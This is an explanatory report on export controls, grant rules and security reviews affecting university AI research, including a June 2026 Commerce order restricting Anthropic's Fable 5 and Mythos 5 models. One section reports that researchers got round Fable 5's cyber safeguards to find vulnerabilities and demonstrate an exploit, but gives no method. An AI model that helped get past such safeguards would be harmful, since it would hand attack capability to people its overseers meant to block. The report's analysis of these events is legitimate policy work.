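A decent argument supports this arrangement. Fundamental research is meant to be published openly, so a rival who infiltrates an open project mostly gains early access. The NSF names "early-stage prepublication information and methods" among the things foreign governments seek. Checking the people on a project protects the researchers' head start, which may be all that is worth protecting if the result is a paper. The argument is weaker for model weights, because anyone who obtains the released weights has a working system.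 Security reviewers could at least read the sharing plan when a project is likely to produce a capable model with military uses. They would approve the release of most university models.

### The budget office's proposal of May 2026

While the NSF was trying to judge projects individually, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed a general ban. OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), published on 29 May, would rewrite the rules for grants across the federal government. Two of its provisions concern foreign partners.

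The broader one, section 200.220, would stop grant recipients from using federal money to support any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. It would apply to travel and to overheads as well as to research costs. A covered country is one that American law or an executive order designates in any of these ways:

- as a foreign adversary
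- as a "country of particular concern"
- as subject to sanctions or restrictions relating to national security, defence or intelligence

The exact number of countries the OMB proposal would cover is unknown. The State Department uses "country of particular concern" for governments that violate religious freedom, and has applied it to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science told Zhang (2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*) that the wording on restrictions could even cover allies, since the Biden administration had placed chip export restrictions on 17 EU countries.

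Covered entities include organisations that are owned or controlled by a covered country, appear on certain US government lists, or are affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services. Most Chinese universities are state-owned, so the ban would cover nearly all of them, far more than the Pentagon's list does. An agency could make an exception if a statute expressly allowed it, or if the agency's head or a delegate found that the activity posed no national security risk and served the national interest.

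The other provision, section 200.202(e), would reserve research awards for American organisations unless a statute or a "compelling interest" justified a foreign recipient. Foreign organisations could still take part as subrecipients or contractors. Agencies would follow a "domestic-first framework" that requires a reason for work abroad, such as access to expertise or data that the United States lacks. A project that needs medical images from patients in Kenya might pass that test easily, but a proposal to work with a good machine learning group in Paris might not, because the United States has many such groups.

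OMB justifies the ban by arguing that a uniform standard would reduce security risks for every agency. Since 2011, a law called the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific permission. OMB cites Congress's judgement about those two agencies as evidence of the danger, but describes no case in which a grant-funded collaboration did harm. It also notes that researchers could continue foreign collaborations with non-federal money. A bill Representative John Moolenaar introduced in May would be stricter, barring researchers from working with listed organisations for as long as they held a federal grant.

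The comparison with the Wolf Amendment is weak. That law covers only bilateral work with one country, as Zhang points out, while the proposal covers many countries and includes multilateral projects. Stand Up for Science argued that a single Chinese researcher in a large consortium could force the Americans to leave. It also warned that grant-funded research could lose its exemption from export controls because of the restrictions. Donovan expected universities to cut their foreign ties rather than apply for exceptions, which is plausible given how cautious they have already been about the Pentagon's list.

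Higher education groups also objected. The University of Washington's *Federal agency developments* reports that the university urged OMB to withdraw the whole proposal, and that OMB had received 496,769 comments by the time comments closed in July. The Association for Psychological Science (APS, 2026) objected to the domestic-first framework and to requiring a senior political appointee's permission for foreign collaboration.

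Publishing a model would remain possible under the proposal, because posting weights for everyone is not obviously an activity "with" a covered entity. Joint software development is harder to classify because the proposal defines covered countries and entities but not collaboration. If a grant-funded team accepts a code correction from an engineer at a Chinese state university, that might count as collaboration or as ordinary maintenance of a public project. Large open-source AI projects regularly receive such contributions from strangers, and the maintainers often don't know where those people work.

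### Congress's block and the agencies' own rules

OMB planned to put the rule into effect by 1 October 2026. However, a short-term funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September bars OMB from issuing or finalising the proposal, or a "substantially similar rule", through 11 December. *More Than a Funding Extension*, a briefing from the accounting and consulting firm BDO, notes that OMB can keep reviewing comments and preparing a final version in the meantime. Agencies can also still use their existing powers to set conditions on individual awards.

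Several agencies have begun to make similar changes themselves. In a letter to Congress reported by Inside Higher Ed, more than 100 organisations, including the Association of American Universities, say that the NSF and the Education Department have proposed rules that mirror OMB's. They add that NASA and the departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development have tried to bring parts of the proposal into their grant policies. They argue that these actions contradict what Congress decided in September.

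The NSF's draft matters most for university AI research, and its critics describe its effect on foreign collaboration differently. *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal*, from the American Council on Education (ACE), says that the council and 24 other associations objected to provisions that would broaden restrictions on certain foreign collaborations. APS says that OMB's limits on foreign collaboration are not in the NSF's draft, but would automatically bind NSF grant holders if OMB finalised them, because the draft requires recipients to follow OMB's rules. Both could be right if ACE meant the NSF's separate plan to bar work with organisations on restricted-party lists.

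Zhang (2026), in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*, found it unclear whether Congress's block covers the agencies' own rules. Lawyers may have to settle the question. Krystal Toups of COGR, an association of research universities, said that the NSF could go ahead despite the block, though it had indicated that it would hold a second comment period first.

As of 5 December 2026, the block has six days left. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reports that negotiators are working towards another stopgap lasting into late March but have no final deal. A new funding law might not renew the block. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an advocacy page, warns that none of the pending funding bills contains the language needed to do so. Rosa DeLauro, the Democrat in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee in January, has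 insisted that any final agreement stop the rule, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). That agreement may come months after the block expires. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has said the office will not implement the rule before 1 January.

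## When published AI research is exempt from export controls

Most AI research that ends in open publication is exempt from export law. That law applies to everyone in the United States, including a student who trains a model on a home computer, whereas a funder's conditions bind only the researchers it funds.

The main rules for dual-use technology are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The exemptions are in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, and a research team can work through them as four questions:

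1. Is the item technology or software?
2. Has the team published it?
3. If not, did it arise from fundamental research, and does the team intend to publish it?
4. Has anyone accepted a restriction on publishing it or on who may take part?

If the team has published the item, it can usually stop at the second question. An unpublished item is exempt only if the answer to the third question is yes and the answer to the fourth is no. The EAR doesn't apply to exempt items, so the recipient's nationality doesn't matter.

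Whether a team that loses the exemption needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. Items that match no entry on the department's control list get the label EAR99, and exporters can often send them abroad without a licence. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* warns that even these may need one for some countries, recipients or uses. Military items come under separate State Department rules with their own definitions.

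### What counts as published

The exemptions cover technology and software but not objects. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security refused two commenters' request to exempt equipment that comes out of fundamental research. A navigation model can therefore be exempt while the drone that carries it is not. Information that doesn't meet the definition of technology is outside the regulations even without an exemption. That probably excludes a dataset of crop photographs, but not test data that an engineer needs to build a jet engine.

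Technology or software counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. One commenter in 2016 called this a loophole, because the site might be obscure and the posting brief, but the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the rule. It also explained that copyright does not count as a restriction on further dissemination.

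Licences for open-weight models often impose restrictions beyond those of copyright. If a licence lets anyone download the weights but forbids passing them on, the model seems not to qualify for the exemption. A licence that allows copying but forbids military use is harder to classify, because it restricts how people use the model rather than who can have it. Hosted access does not publish the weights, because users never receive them.

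Leaked weights are another uncertain case. A commenter pointed out that the definition doesn't seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The bureau agreed and said that other laws deal with such cases.

Some drafts also count as published. Researchers may send material to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or other people doing fundamental research, at home or abroad, if they intend it to become public on acceptance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of such material includes manuscripts, computer-readable datasets, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge". Weights aren't named, but a team that sends them to a foreign co-author for a joint paper has a decent argument that they fit the last phrase. Stony Brook advises researchers to seek a review before emailing unpublished code, which is more cautious than this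 wording requires, but a review would catch cases where the researcher has only vague plans to publish.

The exemption for published research has two exceptions. Files that let a machine make gun parts remain controlled after publication, and so does encryption software unless it meets extra conditions. Ordinary training code is unlikely to be affected, but a group that publishes new methods for training models on encrypted data should check whether the encryption exception applies.

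### Fundamental research before publication

The fundamental research exclusion covers work that has not been published yet. Its definition follows NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open research, and explicitly states that the researchers must not have agreed to restrictions meant to protect commercial secrets or national security.

Both company and university laboratories can use the exclusion. University research is presumed to qualify, but the presumption fails if the work doesn't meet the test. Research can qualify even if no journal accepts the paper, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. In 2016 the bureau dropped a proposed requirement that researchers be free to publish without delay, after a commenter pointed out that delays often have nothing to do with how sensitive the results are. A team can therefore hold a model back until a conference without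 losing the exclusion.

The bureau added software to the exclusion because commenters objected to its 2015 draft, which mentioned only technology. Thirty-two commenters asked it to add software or source code, and some argued that researchers may write their findings in a computer language as well as in a natural one. That argument applies well to AI, where the code often describes the method more exactly than the paper does.

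The table applies the four questions to a single project.

| Item | Before release | After release | How clear the text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Exempt if the team is free to publish and intends to | Exempt | Clear |
| Source code | Same as the paper | Exempt, apart from some encryption code | Clear |
| Dataset | Outside the rules if it isn't technology; otherwise same as the paper | Exempt | Clear, once someone has judged the contents |
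| Weights the team will release | Probably exempt | Exempt if the licence allows onward sharing | Lawyers must infer the first answer; the second is firmer |
| Weights the team keeps private | Subject to the EAR | Does not arise | Clear that the exemption fails, unclear whether weights are technology or software |
| Sponsor's confidential technical data | Subject to the EAR if it is technology | Does not arise | Clear |

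A team can release the paper and code but withhold the weights. Once researchers decide to keep part of their results restricted or proprietary, that part becomes subject to the EAR. The rest stays exempt, according to Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The restricted results qualify for the exemption again when the restrictions on publishing them end.

The publication exemption has an odd effect on AI safety, because export law covers weights that a group withholds because it thinks the model is dangerous, but not the weights of an equally dangerous model that a group publishes. The rule makes more sense for trade secrets, because an owner's wish to keep something private is decent evidence of its value to a rival.

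A laboratory can keep its weights private and still store them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not treat storage as an export if the files are unclassified, have strong end-to-end encryption, and are not deliberately kept in a country under a US arms embargo. If a hacker steals the weights, the hacker, not an unwitting laboratory, has made the unauthorised release, but a laboratory that conspired with the thief would be liable.

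### Whether weights are technology or software

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines software as one or more programs fixed in some medium, and technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. A file of weights contains billions of numbers and no instructions, so it doesn't look much like a program. Someone needs that information to use the model, which suggests that it is technology. But the weights do nothing until a program loads them, and the weights and program together behave like one piece of software.

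The Bureau of Industry and Security's own texts are inconsistent about whether AI models are software or technology. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule written specifically for advanced AI, describes models as "software programs" but puts their weights under technology controls. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so it is better evidence of officials' thinking than of universities' obligations. An earlier control on AI for analysing geographic data listed the product as software and had no separate entry for related technology, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

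How model weights are classified makes no difference if they are open, because both exemptions cover technology and software. A briefing in the National Law Review uses this to explain why the 2025 rule did not restrict open-weight models. For private weights, the classification matters a good deal inside the United States. Showing a foreigner technology or source code can count as an export, but handing over object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, does not.

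The 2025 rule excused companies based in the United States and certain allied countries from needing a licence when their foreign employees saw controlled weights. This suggests that the bureau doesn't regard weights as object code, since it would hardly have needed the exception if it did. Most lawyers would probably advise a laboratory to treat private weights as technology, even though the general definitions don't mention weights. Buchalter (2026), another law firm, warns only that giving a foreign employee "certain AI model training parameters" may require permission.

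A model can also hold technology about subjects other than AI. If a team fine-tunes a model on confidential designs for a controlled radar, the model may be able to reproduce information needed to build one. Just Security argues that such output can be subject to export controls whether a person or a machine produced it, and that the agencies have issued no authoritative guidance. It is harder to tell whether the weights themselves "contain" the design before anyone prompts the model for it.

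### A postdoc and an unreleased model

Suppose Dr Karimi, a postdoc who was born in Iran and became a Canadian citizen in 2022, joins an American laboratory on a temporary visa. For her experiments, she needs the weights of a model that the laboratory has trained but not released.

If she gets them, the laboratory may have made a deemed export, which is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which in her case is Canada, not Iran. If she had a US green card, she wouldn't be a foreign person and the rule wouldn't apply.

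The laboratory should first check whether the model is exempt. If the team intends to publish the weights and nobody has accepted a restriction, the model is not subject to the EAR and there is no deemed export, even if the foreign researcher is a Chinese or Iranian citizen. According to Mondaq, the regulations generally allow such open collaboration even with nationals of countries of concern.

If the laboratory decides to license the model to a company and keep the weights secret, the exemption ends as soon as it makes that decision. This can happen halfway through her contract, and nobody may think to tell the export office. The laboratory then has to classify the weights and check whether sending that class of item to Canada needs a licence. A general model that matches no entry on the control list usually won't need one, but a model that contains controlled radar technology might.

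The laboratory also has to work out what counts as a release, which happens only when Dr Karimi inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or receives it in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough, so giving her an account on the server that stores the weights is not a release until she opens or copies the file. It is debatable whether looking at billions of numbers "reveals" anything, but a laboratory would be rash to rely on that argument if she can load the weights and run the model. If she can only type questions into a chat window, she doesn't receive the weights, but an answer that contained controlled technology could still be a problem.

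Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its Fable 5 model, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a second letter exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for a related model, Mythos 5. Few postdocs will face such an order, but officials can use one to apply nationality rules to people who just use a model.

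### How a project loses the exemption

The commonest danger is a clause in a contract. A company that pays for a project may want the right to approve the paper, and if it can forbid publication, the results are no longer "intended to be published". The bureau accepts two narrower kinds of review by a sponsor:

- a temporary delay to protect patent rights
- a check that the paper doesn't accidentally disclose confidential information the sponsor supplied

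The second kind is hard to apply to AI models because a sponsor can remove a confidential figure from a paper but not from a model's weights. If the sponsor asks the team to withhold the weights because they might reproduce the sponsor's data, the paper can stay exempt while the weights become subject to the EAR.

Restricting who may join the team can also end the exemption. *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, says staff must not have accepted citizenship-based restrictions on the team. A professor who agrees by email to keep Chinese students off a project may therefore create the licensing problem the sponsor hoped to avoid. Export offices worry about such side agreements because they never see them.

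The exclusion covers what arises from the research, not controlled technology or software supplied for it. If an aircraft maker gives a university confidential engine data to train a model, the university must control access to the data even if it will publish everything it learns. In 2016, six commenters complained that the bureau's draft note on inputs arbitrarily narrowed the scope of fundamental research. The bureau simplified the note but kept the principle, which seems right, since otherwise a company could exempt any controlled technology from export controls by lending it to a university researcher.

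The fundamental research exemption also does not cover research equipment or proprietary source code, according to Stony Brook's guide. A model trained on advanced chips in an American laboratory does not lose the exemption because of those chips. But shipping the chips to a partner abroad is an export of hardware, even if the partners plan to publish their results.

### Whether a ban on collaborators has the same effect

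According to Zhang, the advocacy group Stand Up for Science argued that OMB's proposed limits on foreign partners would "disqualify" grant-funded research from the exclusion. The group expected collaborations to cost more and perhaps to require many more licence applications. If the group is right, Pentagon-funded research may already have this problem, because Pentagon awards prohibit working with listed institutions.

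The regulation partly supports the argument. Fundamental research must be free of restrictions accepted for national security reasons, and these aren't limited to restrictions on publishing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples of specific national security controls include limits on the participation of "non-U.S. citizens or other categories of persons". Employees of Chinese state universities could well be such a category.

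But the same note weakens this argument, because results of government-funded research under such controls still qualify for the exemption if the team has satisfied all the controls and is free to publish without restriction. A team that keeps barred partners out and then posts its model meets both conditions. Teams that break the ban are the most likely to lose the exemption.

Before publication the wording is less helpful. A collaboration ban lasts as long as the award, so a lawyer could argue that the team hasn't satisfied it until the award ends. Until then, an unreleased model would be subject to the EAR, and the laboratory would have to consider how the EAR applied to each foreign postdoc who used it. But it is at least as natural to say that a team satisfies a continuing ban as long as nobody breaches it. That reading would also avoid the strange result that following a security rule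 makes ordinary research more restricted.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included an answer about a paper whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. According to that answer, the requirement did not make the paper subject to the EAR, though a researcher who ignored it could face penalties under other laws. The bureau has since replaced the answer, so it shows only past thinking.

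The claim that collaboration bans would disqualify all funded work is therefore overstated, but their effect before publication is uncertain. Universities may still act on the claim, since an export office following advice like Berkeley Lab's, which is to check whether the team has accepted limits on who may join, could easily treat a ban as disqualifying. The bureau could settle the matter by publishing a short answer. It has already said that a general reminder in a grant to obey export law does not count as a specific control.

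### The same release in Europe, Britain and Australia

The bureau wrote in 2016 that its definition of "published" closely matched the wording of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which the United States and other countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The EU, Britain and Australia also base their control lists on it. Exemptions matter only for items on those lists, and a general-purpose model is unlikely to match an entry. The table assumes a model that matches one, such as a model that contains controlled technology for guiding drones.

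| | Weights already public | Unreleased weights from research | Foreign postdoc sees unreleased weights in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exempt | Exempt if the team will publish and has accepted no restriction | Deemed export unless the weights are exempt |
| EU and Britain | Exempt | Exempt only if they count as technology from basic scientific research | Usually not an export |
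| Australia | Generally exempt | Exemption covers basic and applied research meant for publication | Permit needed unless an exception applies |

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation exempts technology and software in the public domain, meaning that anyone can have them without restrictions on passing them on. Its research exemption is much narrower than the American one. It covers "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. A team in Paris developing a model to guide drones could not rely on this exemption before release, because the model has a practical goal, but a team in Boston with the same plans could rely on the American one.

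The European research exemption applies only to technology, so it does not cover model weights if they count as software. Whether weights are software or technology may therefore decide a European case, although American lawyers can often ignore the question. The public-domain exemption describes material that is already available, which makes it unclear whether it covers a first upload. In 2013 a Dutch court held that virologists needed an export licence to publish a paper on bird flu, partly because it did not regard the work as basic research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the paper needed a licence.

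Britain kept the EU's definitions when it left, so it would treat the same release in much the same way. Neither system has a general rule on deemed exports, though both restrict some help to foreigners that could contribute to weapons. Dr Karimi could normally use the unreleased model in a London laboratory without an export licence, but emailing her the weights after she had moved back to Toronto would be an export.

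Australia moved closer to the American system in September 2024, when amendments to its Defence Trade Controls Act began requiring a permit to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside the country. Citizens and permanent residents of about two dozen friendly countries, including Canada, are exempt, so Dr Karimi would probably not need a permit.

The same amendments introduced an exemption for fundamental research, which includes applied work. It has two conditions: researchers must intend to disclose the results, or the results must be of a kind ordinarily published, and disclosure must not be restricted for defence or security reasons. Unlike in the United States, a commercial sponsor's veto over publication does not automatically rule out the exemption under the second condition, though it would make the first harder to meet. Under separate rules for publishing, Australian researchers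 can generally publish dual-use technology without a permit, but the defence minister can forbid a particular publication.

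## Export controls on model weights and on access to models

The Commerce Department has twice gone beyond these general rules to control the most advanced AI models directly. In January 2025 it added the weights of very large private models to its control list, using a numerical threshold that any laboratory could check. In a June 2026 letter to one company about two models, it treated using the models over the internet as an export. Neither control is still in force, but the second left universities unsure how far Commerce thinks its powers extend.

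### The 2025 control on weights

The Biden administration issued the first control in its last days, as part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Sending such weights to anyone in any country required a licence, though organisations in 18 friendly countries, including Canada, Britain and Japan, could qualify for an exception. Applications to send weights to China would normally have failed, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

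The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because a thief can instantly copy them to anywhere in the world. It also considered them the most valuable part of a model, since the architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out. It feared that advanced models would help foreign armies, cyberattackers, and amateurs trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

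Researchers can estimate whether a model comes near the threshold by multiplying three numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are essentially the weights. The six is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. A university model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

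6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

That is about 1/1,200 of the threshold. Fine-tuning the model on another 100 million tokens would add about 0.005% to the total. By the same estimate, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and a training run of that size is far beyond most university budgets.

The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. The bureau described this as its general practice and cited a July 2024 report by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had advised against restricting such models for the time being. The bureau said it wanted to address only the most serious risks and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. Under the exemption, a company that needed a licence to send weights to one customer in Brazil could have published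 them worldwide without one. Few companies would give away such an expensive model to avoid applying for a licence, but the rule did not restrict a university that planned to publish its model anyway.

The bureau also did not restrict hosted access. It wrote that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models through apps and APIs, because the controls concerned where the weights were stored.

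A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Using data from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, by November 2026 a developer could match a January 2025 model at the threshold with about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rule would not cover the newer model.

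### Eighteen months without enforcement

Exporters were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. An agency can't repeal a regulation by press release, so 4E091 remained in the regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO's decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluded that it was. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that refusing to enforce a regulation against anyone effectively suspends it, and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished repealing it.

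The decision did not restart enforcement, but the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of advanced weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule. This was partly because the government has five years to bring a case, which is long enough for another administration to take a different view.

Commerce formally repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the repeal removed 4E091 and that the bureau will take comments until 19 January 2027. Closed weights no longer need a licence merely because of how much computing was used to train them, though the rest of the EAR can still apply.

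### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

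On 12 June, Commerce sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

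Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown also affected the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

On 26 June a second letter allowed about 100 selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, may have been restored first because officials could approve its users by name, whereas Fable was open to the public.

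Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

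### Whether the order was justified

The government's most detailed public defence came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's guardrails, that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Nolan reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

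Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the flaw was. It says the Amazon researchers got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable denied them little they couldn't get elsewhere.

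Officials could fairly reply that on 12 June they didn't know how narrow the flaw was, and that a trick that gets harmless requests past a filter might later work for harmful ones. Those are reasonable grounds for pausing the model briefly but weak grounds for sorting users by nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same trick.

The shutdown also hurt people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says the episode angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and that the order contradicted the administration's own plan to free AI companies from bureaucratic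 rules.

Some critics suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted in bad faith, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

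### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Commerce relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

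The second ground doesn't fit an order that also applied to people with no ties to foreign intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that using this provision to cover every foreign person has no precedent.

Both grounds also require an export, and it is hard to say what Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. Weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them. A model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled cyber tool. Access to the running model might itself be an export, which is how Commerce appears to have treated it.

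This broke with the bureau's earlier advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. The bureau also explained in 2016 that theoretical access is not a release, which is consistent with the opinions.

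According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce would most likely defend the change by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities that way, Commerce could argue, giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code.

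A court might give distillation more weight than the essay does, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers extract its models' abilities this way. But the risk comes from people who send questions in bulk, so it would be a better reason for limiting unusually heavy use than for banning a visiting scientist who wants help with a short program.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic had a plausible defence under the exemption for published software. That defence seems weaker, because anyone could use Fable but nobody outside the company could download it and pass it on.

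The courts may never decide whether Commerce exceeded its authority. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, made that argument, among others, when it sued on 23 June. A week later Commerce lifted the controls, which removed the main harm that Legion wanted the court to stop.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the rule on chips

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give Commerce clearer authority by amending the Export Control Reform Act to let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. This is good but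 not conclusive evidence that the bureau lacks the power, since legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

The bill was still not law in mid-November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless enacted first. If a later Congress passes the same text, published models should stay outside it because they are not subject to the EAR. A university could continue to host an open-weight model for partners abroad, but hosting a private model for them might require a licence if Commerce wrote a rule covering it.

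In November 2026 the bureau claimed some power over remote access without waiting for Congress. The rule that repealed 4E091 also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR.

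This rule controls chips, not models, so it doesn't make a chat with a hosted model an export, but it could still affect some joint research. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that officials will also look at customers outside the listed countries who train models for a company based in one of them. If a university rents a large foreign data centre to train a model with a Chinese company, the operator may want to know who the partner is before accepting the job.

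### What this means for a university

The June order shows that a research group can lose a tool overnight without doing anything wrong. Legion's case is close to what a university might face, because its developers include Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's complaint that it had lost its main development tool "instantaneously". A laboratory that lost access to a hosted model halfway through an experiment could not finish the experiment or repeat earlier runs.

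Researchers who regain access to a model may still be unable to reproduce their earlier results. Anthropic says that Fable's new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and that its system sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It notifies users when this happens. A team comparing results from early June with results from July would have to check which model answered each question, and the safeguards would still differ between the two sets. An open-weight model stored on the university's own machines avoids this difficulty, which is a good reason to use one for experiments that other researchers need to reproduce.

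Foreign staff have more to lose from these controls than their American colleagues. Suppose Dr Karimi, the Canadian postdoc on a temporary visa, had been using Fable 5 in her American laboratory. The ordinary deemed export rule would have treated her as Canadian, but under the June order Anthropic would have needed a licence to give her access because she was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident. Her American colleagues would have lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users like her.

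If a provider develops a way to check users' nationality, a future order could cut off Dr Karimi's access but not her colleagues'. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that AI developers and their customers need to consider whether to have internal controls based on users' nationality. A university should be cautious about following this advice, because keeping foreign researchers off a tool could in practice keep them off the project, and an agreement to limit who may take part can endanger the fundamental research exclusion.

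Section 744.22(b) covers only items subject to the EAR, so it shouldn't apply to model weights that a university has published, or to unpublished weights that qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. On that reading, Commerce could not use the same kind of letter to stop an ordinary academic release, even of a very capable model. But Commerce ignored its own published advice on remote access, so a cautious university lawyer might not count on officials to read the exemptions generously.

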